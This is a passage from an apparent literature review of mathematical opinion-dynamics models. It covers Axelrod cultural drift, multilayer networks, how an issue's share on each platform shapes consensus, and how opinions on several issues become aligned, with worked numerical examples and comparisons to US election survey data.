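People sometimes change an opinion for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. Axelrod called this cultural drift, and in his model it can remove differences between groups that would otherwise last. Klemm and colleagues let the original model settle, changed one random opinion of one random agent, let it settle again and repeated this many times. The population ended up with a single culture. When two neighbouring groups have nothing in common, a chance agreement on one issue is enough for their members to start interacting, and they can then copy each other on the other issues.

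Battiston and colleagues found that diversity was just as fragile on the merged network. With random changes at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it disappeared for every q below 200, and at 6 × 10⁻⁵ for every q below 300. In the layered model with overlap below the critical value, diversity survived at every rate they tried, up to 7 × 10⁻⁵. They conclude that layering could explain why societies stay diverse.

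Much of this resistance has the same cause as the diversity. Suppose Ana and Dev share only the politics layer, and Dev adopts Ana's politics by chance. They can now interact, but they already agree on the only issue they share, so the random change doesn't lead them to copy each other on other issues.

Diversity in the original model also survives random changes more easily in large populations. Klemm and colleagues showed that random changes lead to a single culture only if they are rarer than about one per N ln N steps, where N is the number of agents. This threshold is one change in about 4,000 steps for 625 agents and one in about 14 million for a million agents. If changes are more frequent, new differences arise faster than they die out. Campos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for opinions on a continuous scale, where copying errors kept large populations fragmented and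 constantly changing. A large society might therefore stay diverse without any layers, although its groups would keep forming and dissolving.

Klemm and colleagues also found that similarity hardly matters once random changes are added. When agents copied their neighbours regardless of how much they agreed, the outcome still depended in the same way on the rate of change, the number of opinions and the population size. In the layered model with low overlap, by contrast, the similarity rule keeps agents from influencing each other.

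Separate groups may instead persist because the network itself changes, which does not require a separate network for each issue. *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* (Centola, González-Avella and colleagues, 2007) simulates a network that evolves along with its agents' cultures. On a fixed network, random changes in culture reduced the number of groups to one. When the network could evolve, the groups became isolated from each other and kept their memberships, even though opinions inside each group continued to drift.

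### Consensus on some issues but not others

Layers can also differ in how densely they connect people. Battiston and colleagues gave five issues a dense network, with eight neighbours per agent on average, and five issues a sparse one, with four. All five dense layers were identical, and so were all five sparse layers. When the dense and sparse networks had no links in common, the outcome depended on q:

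| Possible opinions per issue | Five dense issues | Five sparse issues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Consensus | Consensus |
| 60 to 120 | Consensus | Fragmentation |
| Above 120 | Fragmentation | Fragmentation |

In the middle range, the same people agree on half of the issues and stay divided on the other half. The merged network cannot produce this outcome, because the original rule stops only when neighbours agree on everything or nothing. The mixed outcome also appeared when the two networks shared some links, up to a certain overlap.

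Having more neighbours helps because an agent is more likely to share an opinion with at least one of them, and each agreement can lead to others. With five issues and 90 possible opinions on each, an agent with four neighbours has a 20% chance of initially agreeing with at least one of them on at least one issue. With eight neighbours, the chance is 36%.

This result is more robust than the critical overlap. Linked agents share at least five layers, so links that cannot carry influence play no role. When the two networks are completely separate, the model is equivalent to two ordinary Axelrod models running on the same people, and changing the similarity rule within each would make no difference. But if similarity covered all ten issues, agreement on the dense issues would help people influence each other on the sparse ones, and the mixed outcome might disappear. The range of 60 to 120 possible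 opinions is also much larger than the few options that political questions usually offer.

### Two real networks

Battiston and colleagues also ran both models on two real networks. One was the network of 78 Indonesian terrorists described earlier, without its sparse business layer. The other linked 475 scientists at the Pierre Auger Observatory, which studies cosmic rays, through 16 layers of collaboration.

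| | Terrorist network | Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 16 |
| Edge overlap | 0.48 | 0.069 |
| Critical overlap if it equals 2/F | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| Opinions per issue needed for fragmentation, layered | about 20 | 2 |
| Opinions per issue needed for fragmentation, merged | about 50 | over 1,000 |

The terrorist network shows that 2/F is not a general rule. Its overlap is below 0.67, so the population should have been fragmented for any number of possible opinions, but when there were few, a large share of the members ended up in one group. The random networks behind the 2/F estimate all had ten layers and four neighbours per layer, while the terrorists are much better connected, with about 16 neighbours each. The overlap implies that 22% to 45% of linked pairs share at least two layers, so the average member has three to seven neighbours who can influence them. The number of such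 neighbours probably predicts the outcome better than the average overlap does.

The observatory is close to the opposite extreme. An overlap of 0.069 with 16 layers means that the average linked pair shares only 1.1 layers, so at least 89% of linked pairs share exactly one layer and have no influence on each other. It is therefore almost a consequence of the rule that the layered model stayed fragmented with just two possible opinions.

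Both tests used real links but simulated the opinions and the influence. The layers of the terrorist network are types of relationship, not issues on which people hold separate opinions. The tests show that overlap in real networks can be low enough for the choice between a layered and a merged model to matter, but they are not evidence that layering keeps real opinions diverse.

### Many groups instead of two camps

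Both kinds of model can stay diverse, but they produce quite different societies. The difference is easy to miss because Castellano and colleagues call a population with one dominant culture "polarized", while Battiston and colleagues use the same word for fragmentation.

The difference is clearest when each issue has only two possible opinions. Boudourides proved that the original model on a connected network can then end only in full agreement or in exactly two cultures that hold opposite opinions on every issue. In his simulations with two issues on nine networks, between 55% and 77% of runs ended with two opposed cultures, which is polarisation with complete issue alignment. This outcome should be rare with ten issues, because two neighbours almost always share at least one opinion at the start.

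In the layered model with low overlap, ten issues with two opinions each allow 1,024 possible cultures, more than the 625 agents in the simulations. Most agents keep many of their random starting opinions, so the population contains many combinations and the issues are barely aligned. Each issue still divides agents roughly in half because there are only two options, but the split separates different agents on each issue. If an issue has more than two possible opinions, the model has no extremes, since its opinions are unordered labels.

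## What happens when platforms carry the same issues in different proportions?

The layered Axelrod model gives every issue its own network. Real platforms mostly carry the same issues, but people may discuss taxes mainly on one platform and migration mainly on another. In averaging models, we can calculate the effect of such differences exactly.

### One network per issue

As with a single issue, a merged network reproduces averaging over several layers exactly if it weights each layer by its issue share. Let s_mα be the share of issue m on layer α, and w_ij^α the weight that agent i gives to agent j on that layer. The merged weights for issue m are then

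c_ij^m = Σ_α s_mα w_ij^α

These weights are the influence network for issue m. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) uses the same sum for a single issue on any number of layers. All issues have the same network if their shares are the same, but if the shares differ, each issue generally has its own network, even though the people and their contacts are the same.

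An issue's shares describe how its discussion is split between platforms, not how much discussion it gets. If migration is discussed a tenth as much as taxes but split between the platforms in the same way, opinions on migration change more slowly but head for the same end state. Bartel, Burger and Wolfram (2026) derived a similar result for a very large population without platforms in *Multi-Dimensional Opinion Formation*. If people discuss one randomly chosen issue at each meeting instead of all d issues, opinions follow the same course d times more slowly.

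The shares can also determine which opinion people settle on. Suppose that on platform A, Ana gives Ben's opinion a weight of 0.1 and Ben gives hers 0.5, and that on platform B the weights are the other way round. Each keeps the remaining weight on their own opinion. In the invented shares from earlier, 80% of the discussion of taxes and 30% of the discussion of migration take place on platform A. On taxes, Ana gives Ben a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and Ben gives Ana 0.42. Her starting opinion counts for 0.42/(0.18 + 0.42), or 70%, of their consensus. On migration it counts for only 37%. If Ana starts at +1 on both issues and Ben at −1, they settle at 0.4 on taxes and about −0.27 on migration. If everyone's long-run influence were the same on every platform, changing the shares would change how fast people agree but not the opinion they agree on.

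How an issue is divided among platforms also affects how much people gain by exaggerating. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, each agent wants the consensus to be close to its real opinion. It can post different opinions on different platforms, but it is penalised for posting anything other than its real one. Its gain from each platform depends on the square of its influence there, so dividing an issue among platforms weakens manipulation. For example, suppose one agent has 70% of the influence on each of two platforms, another has 30%, and the penalty parameter is 0.5 for both agents. Under the paper's formula, exaggeration raises the stronger agent's influence to about 78% if the issue is on one platform and to 75% if it is split evenly over both. The benefit of splitting can disappear if the penalty for exaggerating is much smaller on one platform, perhaps because users there are anonymous.

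### Four people and two platforms

This example shows how unequal shares affect disagreement and alignment. Platform 1 links Ana with Ben and Cara with Dev. Platform 2 links Ana with Cara and Ben with Dev. At each step, everyone moves to the average of their own opinion and their partner's. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev start at 1, 0.6, −0.6 and −1 on both issue A and issue B, so the correlation between the issues is 1.

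Suppose that people discuss issue A only on platform 1 and issue B only on platform 2. The opinions settle after one step:

| | Start (both issues) | Issue A, end | Issue B, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Cara | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dev | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Disagreement lasts on both issues, but the correlation has fallen to 0. Ana now agrees with Ben on A and with Cara on B. Disagreement, measured by the normalised standard deviation, stays at about 0.8 on issue A but falls to 0.2 on issue B, because platform 1 links people who already nearly agree and platform 2 links opponents.

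If both issues divide evenly between the platforms, the two networks merge into one that connects all four people. Disagreement then halves at every step, and everyone ends at 0 on both issues. A model that pooled the platforms would therefore predict consensus even when separate platforms produce a lasting split.

For shares between these extremes, the opinions have a simple formula. If s is an issue's share on platform 1, then after t steps Ana's opinion on it is 0.8s^t + 0.2(1 − s)^t. The 0.8 is half the gap between the average opinions of the two pairs that platform 1 links, and the 0.2 is half the gap between those of the two pairs that platform 2 links. Each gap shrinks according to the share of the platform that bridges it. The table gives some results when issue B has the opposite shares to issue A:

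| Share of A on platform 1 | Share of B on platform 1 | Steps for the split on A to halve | Correlation after 1 step | Correlation after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | never | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 10% | 7 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 30% | 2 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unequal shares remove the alignment much faster than they shrink the split between the two camps. With 10% of each issue on its minor platform, the correlation is almost gone after three steps, while the split on A is still 73% of its original size.

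Two issues that are split across platforms in the same proportions can become aligned even when nothing else connects them. Suppose that issue B starts at 1, −0.6, 0.6 and −1 instead, so its correlation with A is only 0.47. If both issues are 90% on platform 1, the correlation is 0.92 after one step and 0.999 after two. On both issues, the gap between Ana and Ben on one side and Cara and Dev on the other closes most slowly, so it soon accounts for nearly all the remaining disagreement. This alignment usually develops on larger networks too, although people may disagree very little by the time it appears. Cross-issue coupling can also align issues, but it plays no part here.

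### How much difference a small leak makes

In the illustration, opinions on issue A stay split forever only if platform 2 carries none of it. Any share above zero eventually leads to consensus, though the time this takes changes more gradually with the share. When the share is 1%, the split halves about every 69 steps, and at 10% it halves about every 7. If a step stands for a week, 69 steps is about 16 months, and events might easily change people's opinions first.

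A leak has this effect because platform 1 alone consists of two disconnected pairs. If the main platform connects everyone, a small leak matters much less. *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks* proves that, in this case, the merged consensus approaches the main layer's own as the other layer's weight shrinks, with a difference at most proportional to that weight.

Talebi (2024), in *Opinion dynamics on switching networks*, found the same contrast for a platform that people visit only occasionally. In his model, agents use the first layer at every step and, once every k steps, divide their attention equally between the first and second layers. If the first layer is connected and k is large, opinions converge almost as they would without the second layer. If the first layer is disconnected, the time to consensus generally grows in proportion to k. Applied to the four people, his rule halves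 the split on A once every k steps. Talebi confirmed the results on 1,000 random networks.

Under bounded confidence, a leak can only reunite people whose opinions are close enough for them to influence each other. In the illustration, partners start 0.4 apart on platform 1 and 1.6 apart on platform 2. If the bound lies between these values, nobody influences anybody on platform 2, so the split on A survives any leak. If issue B is discussed only on platform 2, opinions on it stay at their starting values, and their correlation with opinions on A is still 0.97. Separating the issues therefore removes alignment only if people are influenced by the opponents they meet.

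When opinions start out spread along the whole scale, occasional contact with the wider population reduces fragmentation. De Bruyn and Rocha (2026), in *Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics*, simulated 1,000 agents with about ten neighbours each. At each step, an active agent meets a random neighbour or, with probability P_r, a random member of the whole population, as if browsing a platform's public feed. Small values of P_r produced most of the fall in the number of large opinion clusters, and raising P_r further made little difference. The fall was largest in networks where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, which had the most clusters without the feed.

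This effect depends on whom the feed shows. De Bruyn and Rocha also let agents pick users in proportion to their popularity, which grew each time someone picked them and occasionally jumped when a post went viral. When the jumps were large, a few users received most of the attention. This concentration had little effect with P_r at 0.1, but when half of all contacts went through the feed, the popular users could pull others into two camps at confidence bounds where the population otherwise reached consensus. A second platform can therefore keep people divided if a few users dominate it.

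### Majority votes and communities

The majority-vote model by Peng and Porter has only one issue, but its layer preference works as an issue share. When the majorities on the two layers conflict, an agent sides with layer 1 with probability 1 − f₂, as described earlier. When they agree, it adopts the opposite opinion with probability f₁, which is the noise. The agent's behaviour is exactly the same if it picks one layer, follows the majority there and does the opposite with probability f₁. The probability of picking layer 2 has to be

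s₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/(1 − 2f₁)

With noise of 0.1, for example, f₂ = 0.5 gives layer 2 a share of 50% and f₂ = 0.26 gives it 20%. Two issues with different shares on the same platforms can therefore be modelled as two runs of this model with different values of f₂.

Each layer has two equally large communities, and agents have more links inside their own community than to the other. A parameter ν sets how closely the communities match across the two layers. At ν = 1, everyone belongs to the same community on both layers. At ν = 0.5, an agent's community on one layer gives no information about its community on the other, as with the pairs in the four-person illustration.

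Peng and Porter found that the population can settle in three ways. In the fully mixed state, both opinions are equally common in every community. In a consensus state, the same opinion has the majority everywhere. In a polarised state, different communities favour different opinions. They simulated networks in which agents had 60 neighbours per layer on average, a quarter of them in the other community. For these networks, their approximate equations give the following noise levels when both layers have equal influence:

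| Match between communities (ν) | Consensus can last | Polarisation can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unrelated) | below about 0.42 | never |
| 0.75 | below about 0.42 | below about 0.18 |
| 1 (identical) | below about 0.42 | below about 0.28 |

Whether the two platforms' communities match has no effect on when consensus can last, but it strongly affects polarisation. If they match, an agent hears the same side on both platforms, but otherwise many agents hear a different side on each and can carry opinions between the camps.

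The simulations showed the same pattern, but the polarised states broke down at somewhat lower noise than in the equations, and the gap was larger with 5,000 agents than with 15,000. The simulated populations started out split along the communities of layer 1, so the simulations show that a split can last but not that it would arise from random opinions. In the equal-influence case, consensus can last wherever polarisation can, and which one occurs depends partly on the starting opinions.

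Unequal influence makes polarisation easier to sustain when the communities do not match. Peng and Porter found that polarisation lasted over a much wider range of settings at f₂ = 0.26 than at 0.5. They also found, but could not explain, that when the communities matched poorly, polarisation survived at high noise but not at low noise. The formula for s₂ suggests a reason. If f₂ stays fixed, more noise lowers layer 2's share. At f₂ = 0.26, the share falls from 20% at a noise level of 0.1 to 10% at 0.2. For unrelated communities, Peng and Porter's equations make polarisation unstable at the lower noise level and stable at the higher one. So a layer with unrelated communities can break up the camps only if it carries enough of the issue.

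Two issues can therefore end differently on the same two platforms. At a noise level of 0.2 with unrelated communities, an issue with 10% of its influence on layer 2 can stay polarised, while one with its influence spread equally across both layers cannot. If the communities are identical and the layers equally dense, the way an issue's influence is spread makes no difference, and all issues that stay polarised divide people in the same way. If the communities were unrelated, two issues on separate layers would divide people differently. In general, the correlation between two such divisions cannot exceed 2ν − 1 in absolute value, and noise makes it smaller.

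### Favouring an issue and favouring an answer

A platform can carry a lot of discussion about taxes without favouring either side. When taxes make up a large share of the discussion, the people a user meets there strongly influence the user's view of taxes, whatever those people think. In *Interplay between consensus and coherence in a model of interacting opinions* (2015), each agent has a separate opinion on each layer, and a layer can also favour an answer through a media force that pushes all opinions there towards +1 or −1.

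The difference between changing an issue's share and favouring one answer to it is clearest when everyone already agrees. Suppose that all agents in an averaging model hold an opinion of 0.2 on taxes. Changing how much of each platform is about taxes has no effect, because every average of their opinions is still 0.2. But if agents on one platform also gave a weight of 5% to a source fixed at 1, they would move towards 1, halving the remaining distance about every 14 steps. Two platforms can also favour opposite answers, and the outcome then depends on how opinions pass between them.

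The effects of uneven issue proportions and a biased feed are harder to tell apart in data. If most users of a platform support higher taxes and the platform has a large share of that issue, it pushes everyone towards support, much as a biased feed would. Unlike the push from a fixed bias, this one would reverse if the platform's users changed their minds.

### How close published models come

No published model seems to vary the shares of several issues across several platforms. Of the closest models, the one in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) has several connected issues but a single influence matrix for all of them, which amounts to equal shares. Bartel and colleagues let people differ in how important they find each issue, but importance affects how similar two people seem to each other, not where they discuss an issue, and their model has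 no network.

Other models give each issue its own network. *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (2017) gives the example of a cabinet whose ministers all discuss defence, economic growth, social security and foreign policy but give each other different weights on each. Ahn, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperative opinion dynamics on multiple interdependent topics*, use a matrix of weights for each link, so its strength can vary by topic. Neither builds these networks out of platforms. Abedinzadeh and Akyol's framework is closer to what is needed, since it accepts any influence matrix for each topic and splits into independent single-topic models when nothing connects the topics. A modeller could calculate each matrix from a table of each issue's share on each platform and run that model unchanged.

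Models whose layers differ usually vary something other than the mix of issues. Li (2025), in *Pairwise Attraction-Repulsion on Multilayer Social Networks*, gives agents a separate opinion on each layer and lets the strength of influence differ by layer. But when two agents interact, the model averages their updated opinions over all the layers that link them. Under Li's conditions for consensus, all agents' opinions on all layers converge to the average of the starting opinions. If the layers represented issues, people would end up with the same opinion value for taxes as for migration.

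Sienkiewicz and Chmiel (2026), in *Dynamics-structure interchangeability in binary opinion models on multiplex networks*, gave the two layers different levels of noise, which they say nobody had examined before. Their agents hold one opinion and change it only if the rules on both layers would change it. In several models, this system behaved almost like one where both layers had equal noise but only some agents used both. The two systems differed by only around 5% even when half the agents used both layers. The overall level of agreement is therefore not enough to tell whether platforms work differently or just share some of their users, and unequal issue shares could be just as hard to detect from such data.

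## How do opinions on different issues come to line up?

In averaging models, equal issue shares can align opinions on two issues, but the disagreement tends to fade. Modellers usually add coupling between issues to explain lasting alignment. Most of their models put all the issues on a single network.

### A matrix of dependence between issues

*Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, by Parsegov, Proskurnikov, Tempo and Friedkin, presents a linear model of how opinions on different issues affect each other. It rests on the psychological idea that contradictory beliefs cause discomfort, which people reduce by changing some of those beliefs. In the paper's example, someone who becomes convinced that fish is healthy will probably view salmon more favourably too.

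At each step, an agent averages the opinions of its neighbours and itself on each issue, mixes those averages across issues, and combines the result with its own starting opinion:

x_i(t+1) = h_i C Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − h_i) x_i(0)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's list of opinions, and h_i is its openness, from 0 (it never changes its mind) to 1 (it forgets where it started). C is the issue-dependence matrix, whose entries set how much each issue depends on the others. In the example, it is:

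| | Average view of fish | Average view of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| New view of fish | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New view of salmon | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Parsegov and colleagues applied it to four people, using influence weights that researchers had estimated from an experiment with a small group. Person 3 likes fish, dislikes salmon and never changes their mind. The table gives each person's opinions of fish and salmon, in that order:

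| | Start | End, separate issues | End, coupled issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 25, 25 | 60, −19.3 | 39.2, 12 |
| Person 2 | 25, 15 | 60, −21.5 | 39, 10.1 |
| Person 3 | 75, −50 | 75, −50 | 75, −50 |
| Person 4 | 85, 5 | 75, −23.2 | 56, 5.3 |

At the end of the coupled run, the average opinion that reaches person 1 is 57.1 on fish and −12.6 on salmon. The matrix turns these into 0.8 × 57.1 + 0.2 × (−12.6) = 43.2 and 0.3 × 57.1 + 0.7 × (−12.6) = 8.3. Person 1 has an openness of 0.78, so their starting opinions count for the other 22%, which gives 39.2 on fish and 12 on salmon. Without coupling, person 3 would have turned everyone against salmon, but here the general liking for fish prevents that.

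Coupling makes each person's opinions more consistent, but it doesn't necessarily align them across the group. The correlation between liking fish and liking salmon is about −0.65 when the issues are separate and −0.92 when they are coupled. Person 3 ignores the coupling matrix and stays far from the others, and one person can dominate the correlation in a group of four. In a large population, the same matrix would tend to create positive correlation. If the averages reaching different people varied independently and equally on the two issues, the mixed values would have a correlation of about 0.61.

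Negative entries in the matrix can represent opposed issues, such as vegetarian and all-meat diets. If no entry is negative and each row adds up to 1, as in the fish example, opinions stay within their initial range, as in ordinary averaging. Lasting disagreement then depends on people's attachment to their starting opinions. If no one were attached to their starting opinions and the network allowed consensus, the fish matrix would bring all opinions on both issues to the same number.

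*Signed DeGroot-Friedkin Dynamics with Interdependent Topics* later extended the linear model by giving each agent its own matrix and letting some agents push others away. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) studies people who each minimise a penalty for disagreeing with their neighbours and with their own private opinion. If influence is mutual and penalties grow with the square of the difference, the total penalty they end up with is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible total. The bound is the same for one issue as for many interdependent ones.

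### Reinforcement and overlapping arguments

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, proposed a model in which unrelated starting opinions can become both extreme and aligned. For two issues, u and v, agent i's opinion on u changes at the rate

dx_i^u/dt = −x_i^u + K Σ_j A_ij(t) tanh(α (x_j^u + cos δ · x_j^v))

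The equation for v is the same with u and v swapped. The first term makes opinions fade towards neutral unless contacts keep renewing them. In the second term, A_ij(t) is 1 if agents i and j are in contact at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so even an extreme contact has limited influence. Each contact pushes an agent towards the contact's side of the issue, so like-minded agents make each other more extreme and opponents moderate each other.

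The parameter α represents how controversial the issues are. People with moderate opinions have almost no influence on others when α is small, but nearly as much as people with extreme opinions when it is large.

The angle δ represents how much the arguments people use on the two issues overlap. At 90 degrees, cos δ is 0 and the issues share no arguments. At 45 degrees, it is about 0.71. For example, rights for same-sex couples and rights for transgender people probably share many arguments. Suppose Ben's opinion is 1 on the first and 0 on the second, K and α are both 3, and the angle is 45 degrees. Contact with Ben pushes Ana's opinion on the first issue with a strength of 3 × tanh(3) = 2.99 and on the second with 3 × tanh(2.12) = 2.92, so she changes her mind about transgender rights although Ben has no opinion on them. If α were 0.05, the pushes would be only 0.15 and 0.11.

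Agents choose their contacts again at every step. Most are rarely active, but an active agent contacts ten others, favouring those with similar opinions. The chance of picking someone is proportional to d^−β, where d is the distance between the two agents' opinions on both issues together and β is the strength of this preference, called homophily. With β = 3, an agent is one-eighth as likely to pick someone twice as far away.

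### Three outcomes

Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents and two issues, with K and β both set to 3. Starting opinions were random and uncorrelated, with a variance of 2.5 on each issue. Three kinds of outcome appeared:

| Outcome | Controversialness (α) | Overlap (cos δ) | Final variance on each issue | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Uncorrelated polarisation | 3 | 0 | 7.2–7.3 | 0.02 |
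| Aligned polarisation | 3 | 0.71 | 11.2 | about 1 |

In the first case, everyone drifted to a neutral opinion. In the second, the population split into four camps, one for each combination of stances. In the third, only two camps remained, one for both issues and one against both. When the issues overlap, agents who are for one and against the other send weak signals because their two opinions partly cancel out. Someone with opinions (1, −1) has a combined signal of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 on the first issue, compared with 1.71 for someone with opinions (1, 1).

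The switch from consensus to polarisation happens at a critical level of controversialness. A simplified version of the model, in which agents meet only people who hold the same opinions, gives it as

α_c = 1 / (2Km⟨a⟩ (1 + cos δ))

Here m is the number of others that an active agent contacts and ⟨a⟩ is the average chance of being active, which is about 0.04 with the settings used. The critical level is then about 0.41 without overlap and 0.24 with an overlap of 0.71. More frequent contact also lowers the critical level, so Baumann and colleagues suggest that even less controversial issues could produce aligned camps on social media.

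Adding issues should make this easier still. If all T issues overlap equally, the paper's equations imply that 1 + cos δ becomes 1 + (T − 1) cos δ. With cos δ = 0.1, that is 1.1 for two issues and 1.9 for ten. The paper's formula for more than two issues has the opposite trend, but it doesn't follow from the earlier equations.

The paper also concludes that more controversial issues are more likely to be aligned. This holds near the point where consensus breaks down, where even a tiny overlap is enough, but not in general. In the simplified equations with an overlap of 0.1, aligned camps are the only stable kind when α is between about 0.37 and 0.50. At higher α, camps with mixed stances are also stable, because tanh is close to its maximum and even their weak signals are enough to sustain them. Very controversial issues therefore need a larger overlap to become aligned.

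Homophily is necessary for polarisation of either kind. When Baumann and colleagues set β, the strength of homophily, to 0 or 1, the whole population became extreme on the same side. At 1.25 the population split, but into less distinct camps than at 3.

Opinions on two issues with no overlap can still become aligned through a third issue that overlaps with both. In simulations with three unrelated issues, the correlations between them were 0.11 to 0.17. When the third issue overlapped with the other two, all three correlations rose to about 1. A survey that left out the third issue would show opinions on two apparently unrelated issues to be almost perfectly correlated.

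Issues can also differ in how controversial they are (α). When two issues had α values of 0.05 and 3 and did not overlap, agents reached consensus on the calm issue and polarised on the controversial one. If the issues overlapped by 0.71, the simplified equations suggest that opinions on them would align, but only the controversial issue would be polarised. The camps would settle about 2.45 on either side of neutral on that issue, compared with 0.24 on the calm one.

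### The same mechanism on a fixed network

People can't always choose new contacts at every step. *Ideological polarization in static networks* therefore puts 10,000 agents on a fixed random network with ten neighbours each on average. Homophily now determines how much weight an agent gives each neighbour, rather than whom it meets. A fourth outcome appears, in which the population polarises on one issue and agrees on the other.

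When influence is strong and everyone is linked to everyone else, two aligned camps are stable if homophily, β, is above 1. Four camps are stable only if β is at least 1.145 without overlap, and higher with it. On the random network, polarised states also appeared below β = 1. These states are not truly stable, but they lasted a very long time because each agent hears only a few others. In this range, even a weak overlap sorted the population into two aligned camps.

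A second issue also moderates opinions on the first, even when the two have no arguments in common. In simulations with β at 0.6, agents who were polarised on two unrelated issues held milder views on each than agents polarised on only one. Suppose Ana and Cara disagree on taxes but agree on migration. Their agreement on migration makes their views closer overall, so each gives more weight to the other's view on taxes. The effect disappears when the issues align, because agents then agree on both issues or on neither.

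### Comparison with election surveys

The American National Election Studies ask a representative sample of Americans about many political issues. Baumann and colleagues used the 2016 edition, with 4,270 respondents. They kept 67 questions that measure both the direction and the strength of an opinion, and left out those about parties and candidates. Ignoring its sign, the correlation between two questions was 0.2 on average, but it varied widely. They found pairs that resembled each outcome of the model:

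- **Consensus:** free trade agreements and the use of military force (correlation 0.02)
- **Uncorrelated polarisation:** Obama's health care law and whether voting is a duty (0.03)
- **Aligned polarisation:** a border wall with Mexico and which bathrooms transgender people should use (0.45)

The last correlation is nearly as high as the 0.50 between opinions on transgender bathrooms and on wedding services for same-sex couples, though the arguments on those two issues are much more obviously related.

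The survey supports the model only loosely. In the simulations, opinions on overlapping controversial issues have a correlation close to 1, far higher than in any of these examples. In the survey, questions with more polarised answers were only slightly more correlated than others. The survey also doesn't record who talks to whom or how opinions change, so it can't be used to test the mechanism. Baumann and colleagues suggest social media as a source of such data.

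The fixed-network study tried to fit the data more closely, using 11 questions from the 2020 edition, which form 55 pairs. For each pair, it compared the distribution of answers with simulations at many combinations of homophily and overlap, and picked the combination that matched best on average. Pairs with consensus or polarisation on only one issue matched best at low homophily and no overlap. Pairs with polarisation on both issues split into two groups, one with high homophily and low overlap and the other with low homophily and high overlap.

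This shows that the model can distinguish different patterns of answers. It is weaker evidence that the parameters measure anything real, because some best match exists for any data. The same people answered all 11 questions, yet the fitted homophily is strong for some pairs of questions and weak for others. That could be right if people choose their contacts mainly by their views on certain issues, but we can't tell from the survey whether they do.

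### How aligned opinions come apart

Alignment might also affect how easily a polarised population can reach agreement. Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2022), in *Modeling Explosive Opinion Depolarization in Interdependent Topics*, studied this with a "social compass", where two opinions become a point on a plane. The point's direction is the combination of stances, and its distance from the centre is the agent's conviction, ρ. An agent's direction θ changes at the rate

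dθ_i/dt = ρ_i sin(φ_i − θ_i) + (K/N) Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i)

The first term pulls the agent back to its starting direction, φ, and is stronger for people with more conviction. The second pulls it towards the other N − 1 agents, with influence strength K. Agreement is 0 when the directions cancel out and 1 when they are identical. If everyone has a conviction of 1, the equations give:

| Influence (K) | Two aligned camps | Four camps, as influence rises | Four camps, as influence falls |
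|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Two aligned camps start to converge gradually when the strength of influence, K, reaches 1. Four evenly spaced camps don't move until K reaches 2, when agreement jumps to about 0.9. They then stay in agreement until K falls below about 1.53. Agreement also jumps for partly aligned camps if the angle between neighbouring camps is more than about 53 degrees. The four camps need more influence because a common direction mainly turns people who stand at right angles to it. With two camps, everyone stands at right angles to the common direction, but with four, some people already face towards or away from it, whatever it is.

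Ojer and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated how people influence each other, starting from real opinions in the 2016 election survey. The simulated population converged gradually on religious guidance in daily life and refusing services to same-sex couples, where opinions were aligned. It converged abruptly on birthright citizenship and sending troops to fight Islamic militants, where opinions were unrelated. These results depend on dropping all respondents whose conviction was below the median, because the abrupt convergence disappears when many people have weak convictions.

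The population in this model can also agree on a combination of opinions that nobody held at the start. If one camp supports both issues and the other opposes both, everyone ends up supporting one issue and opposing the other. This happens because convictions never change, so two opposed camps can't settle on neutral opinions.

The two lines of work reach opposite conclusions about whether alignment makes polarisation harder to undo. In the social compass model, aligned camps break down at half the influence needed to break down four camps. In the fixed-network model, aligned camps survive with less homophily than four camps need, because their members have nobody left with whom they partly agree. The second result seems more relevant to real disputes, since people can become less convinced as well as change sides.

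*Social Network Heterogeneity Promotes Depolarization of Multidimensional Correlated Opinions* (Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras, 2023) extends the compass model to more issues and to networks. In its equations, the threshold for D unrelated issues is D/(D − 1), which falls from 2 with two issues to 1.25 with five. The jump also disappears at five issues or more. On networks with very well-connected agents, aligned camps converged even when influence was weak, unless those agents shared the same starting opinion. Part of this effect comes from the choice to add up neighbours' influence instead of averaging it, which puts an agent with 100 neighbours under far more pressure than one with five.

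Two populations with the same threshold can still converge at very different speeds. Sampson and Restrepo (2026), in *Low-dimensional Dynamics of the Social Compass Model*, showed that the threshold depends only on the average of 1/ρ, while the speed depends on the whole distribution of convictions. For two aligned camps, early agreement grows at a rate g that solves

K × average of 1/(ρ + g) = 1

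Suppose everyone in one population has a conviction ρ of 1, while in another 9% have a conviction of 0.1 and 91% have 9.1. The average of 1/ρ is 1 in both, so both start to converge at K = 1. But at K = 1.1, early agreement doubles about every 7 units of time in the first population and about every 62 in the second.

### Other explanations of alignment

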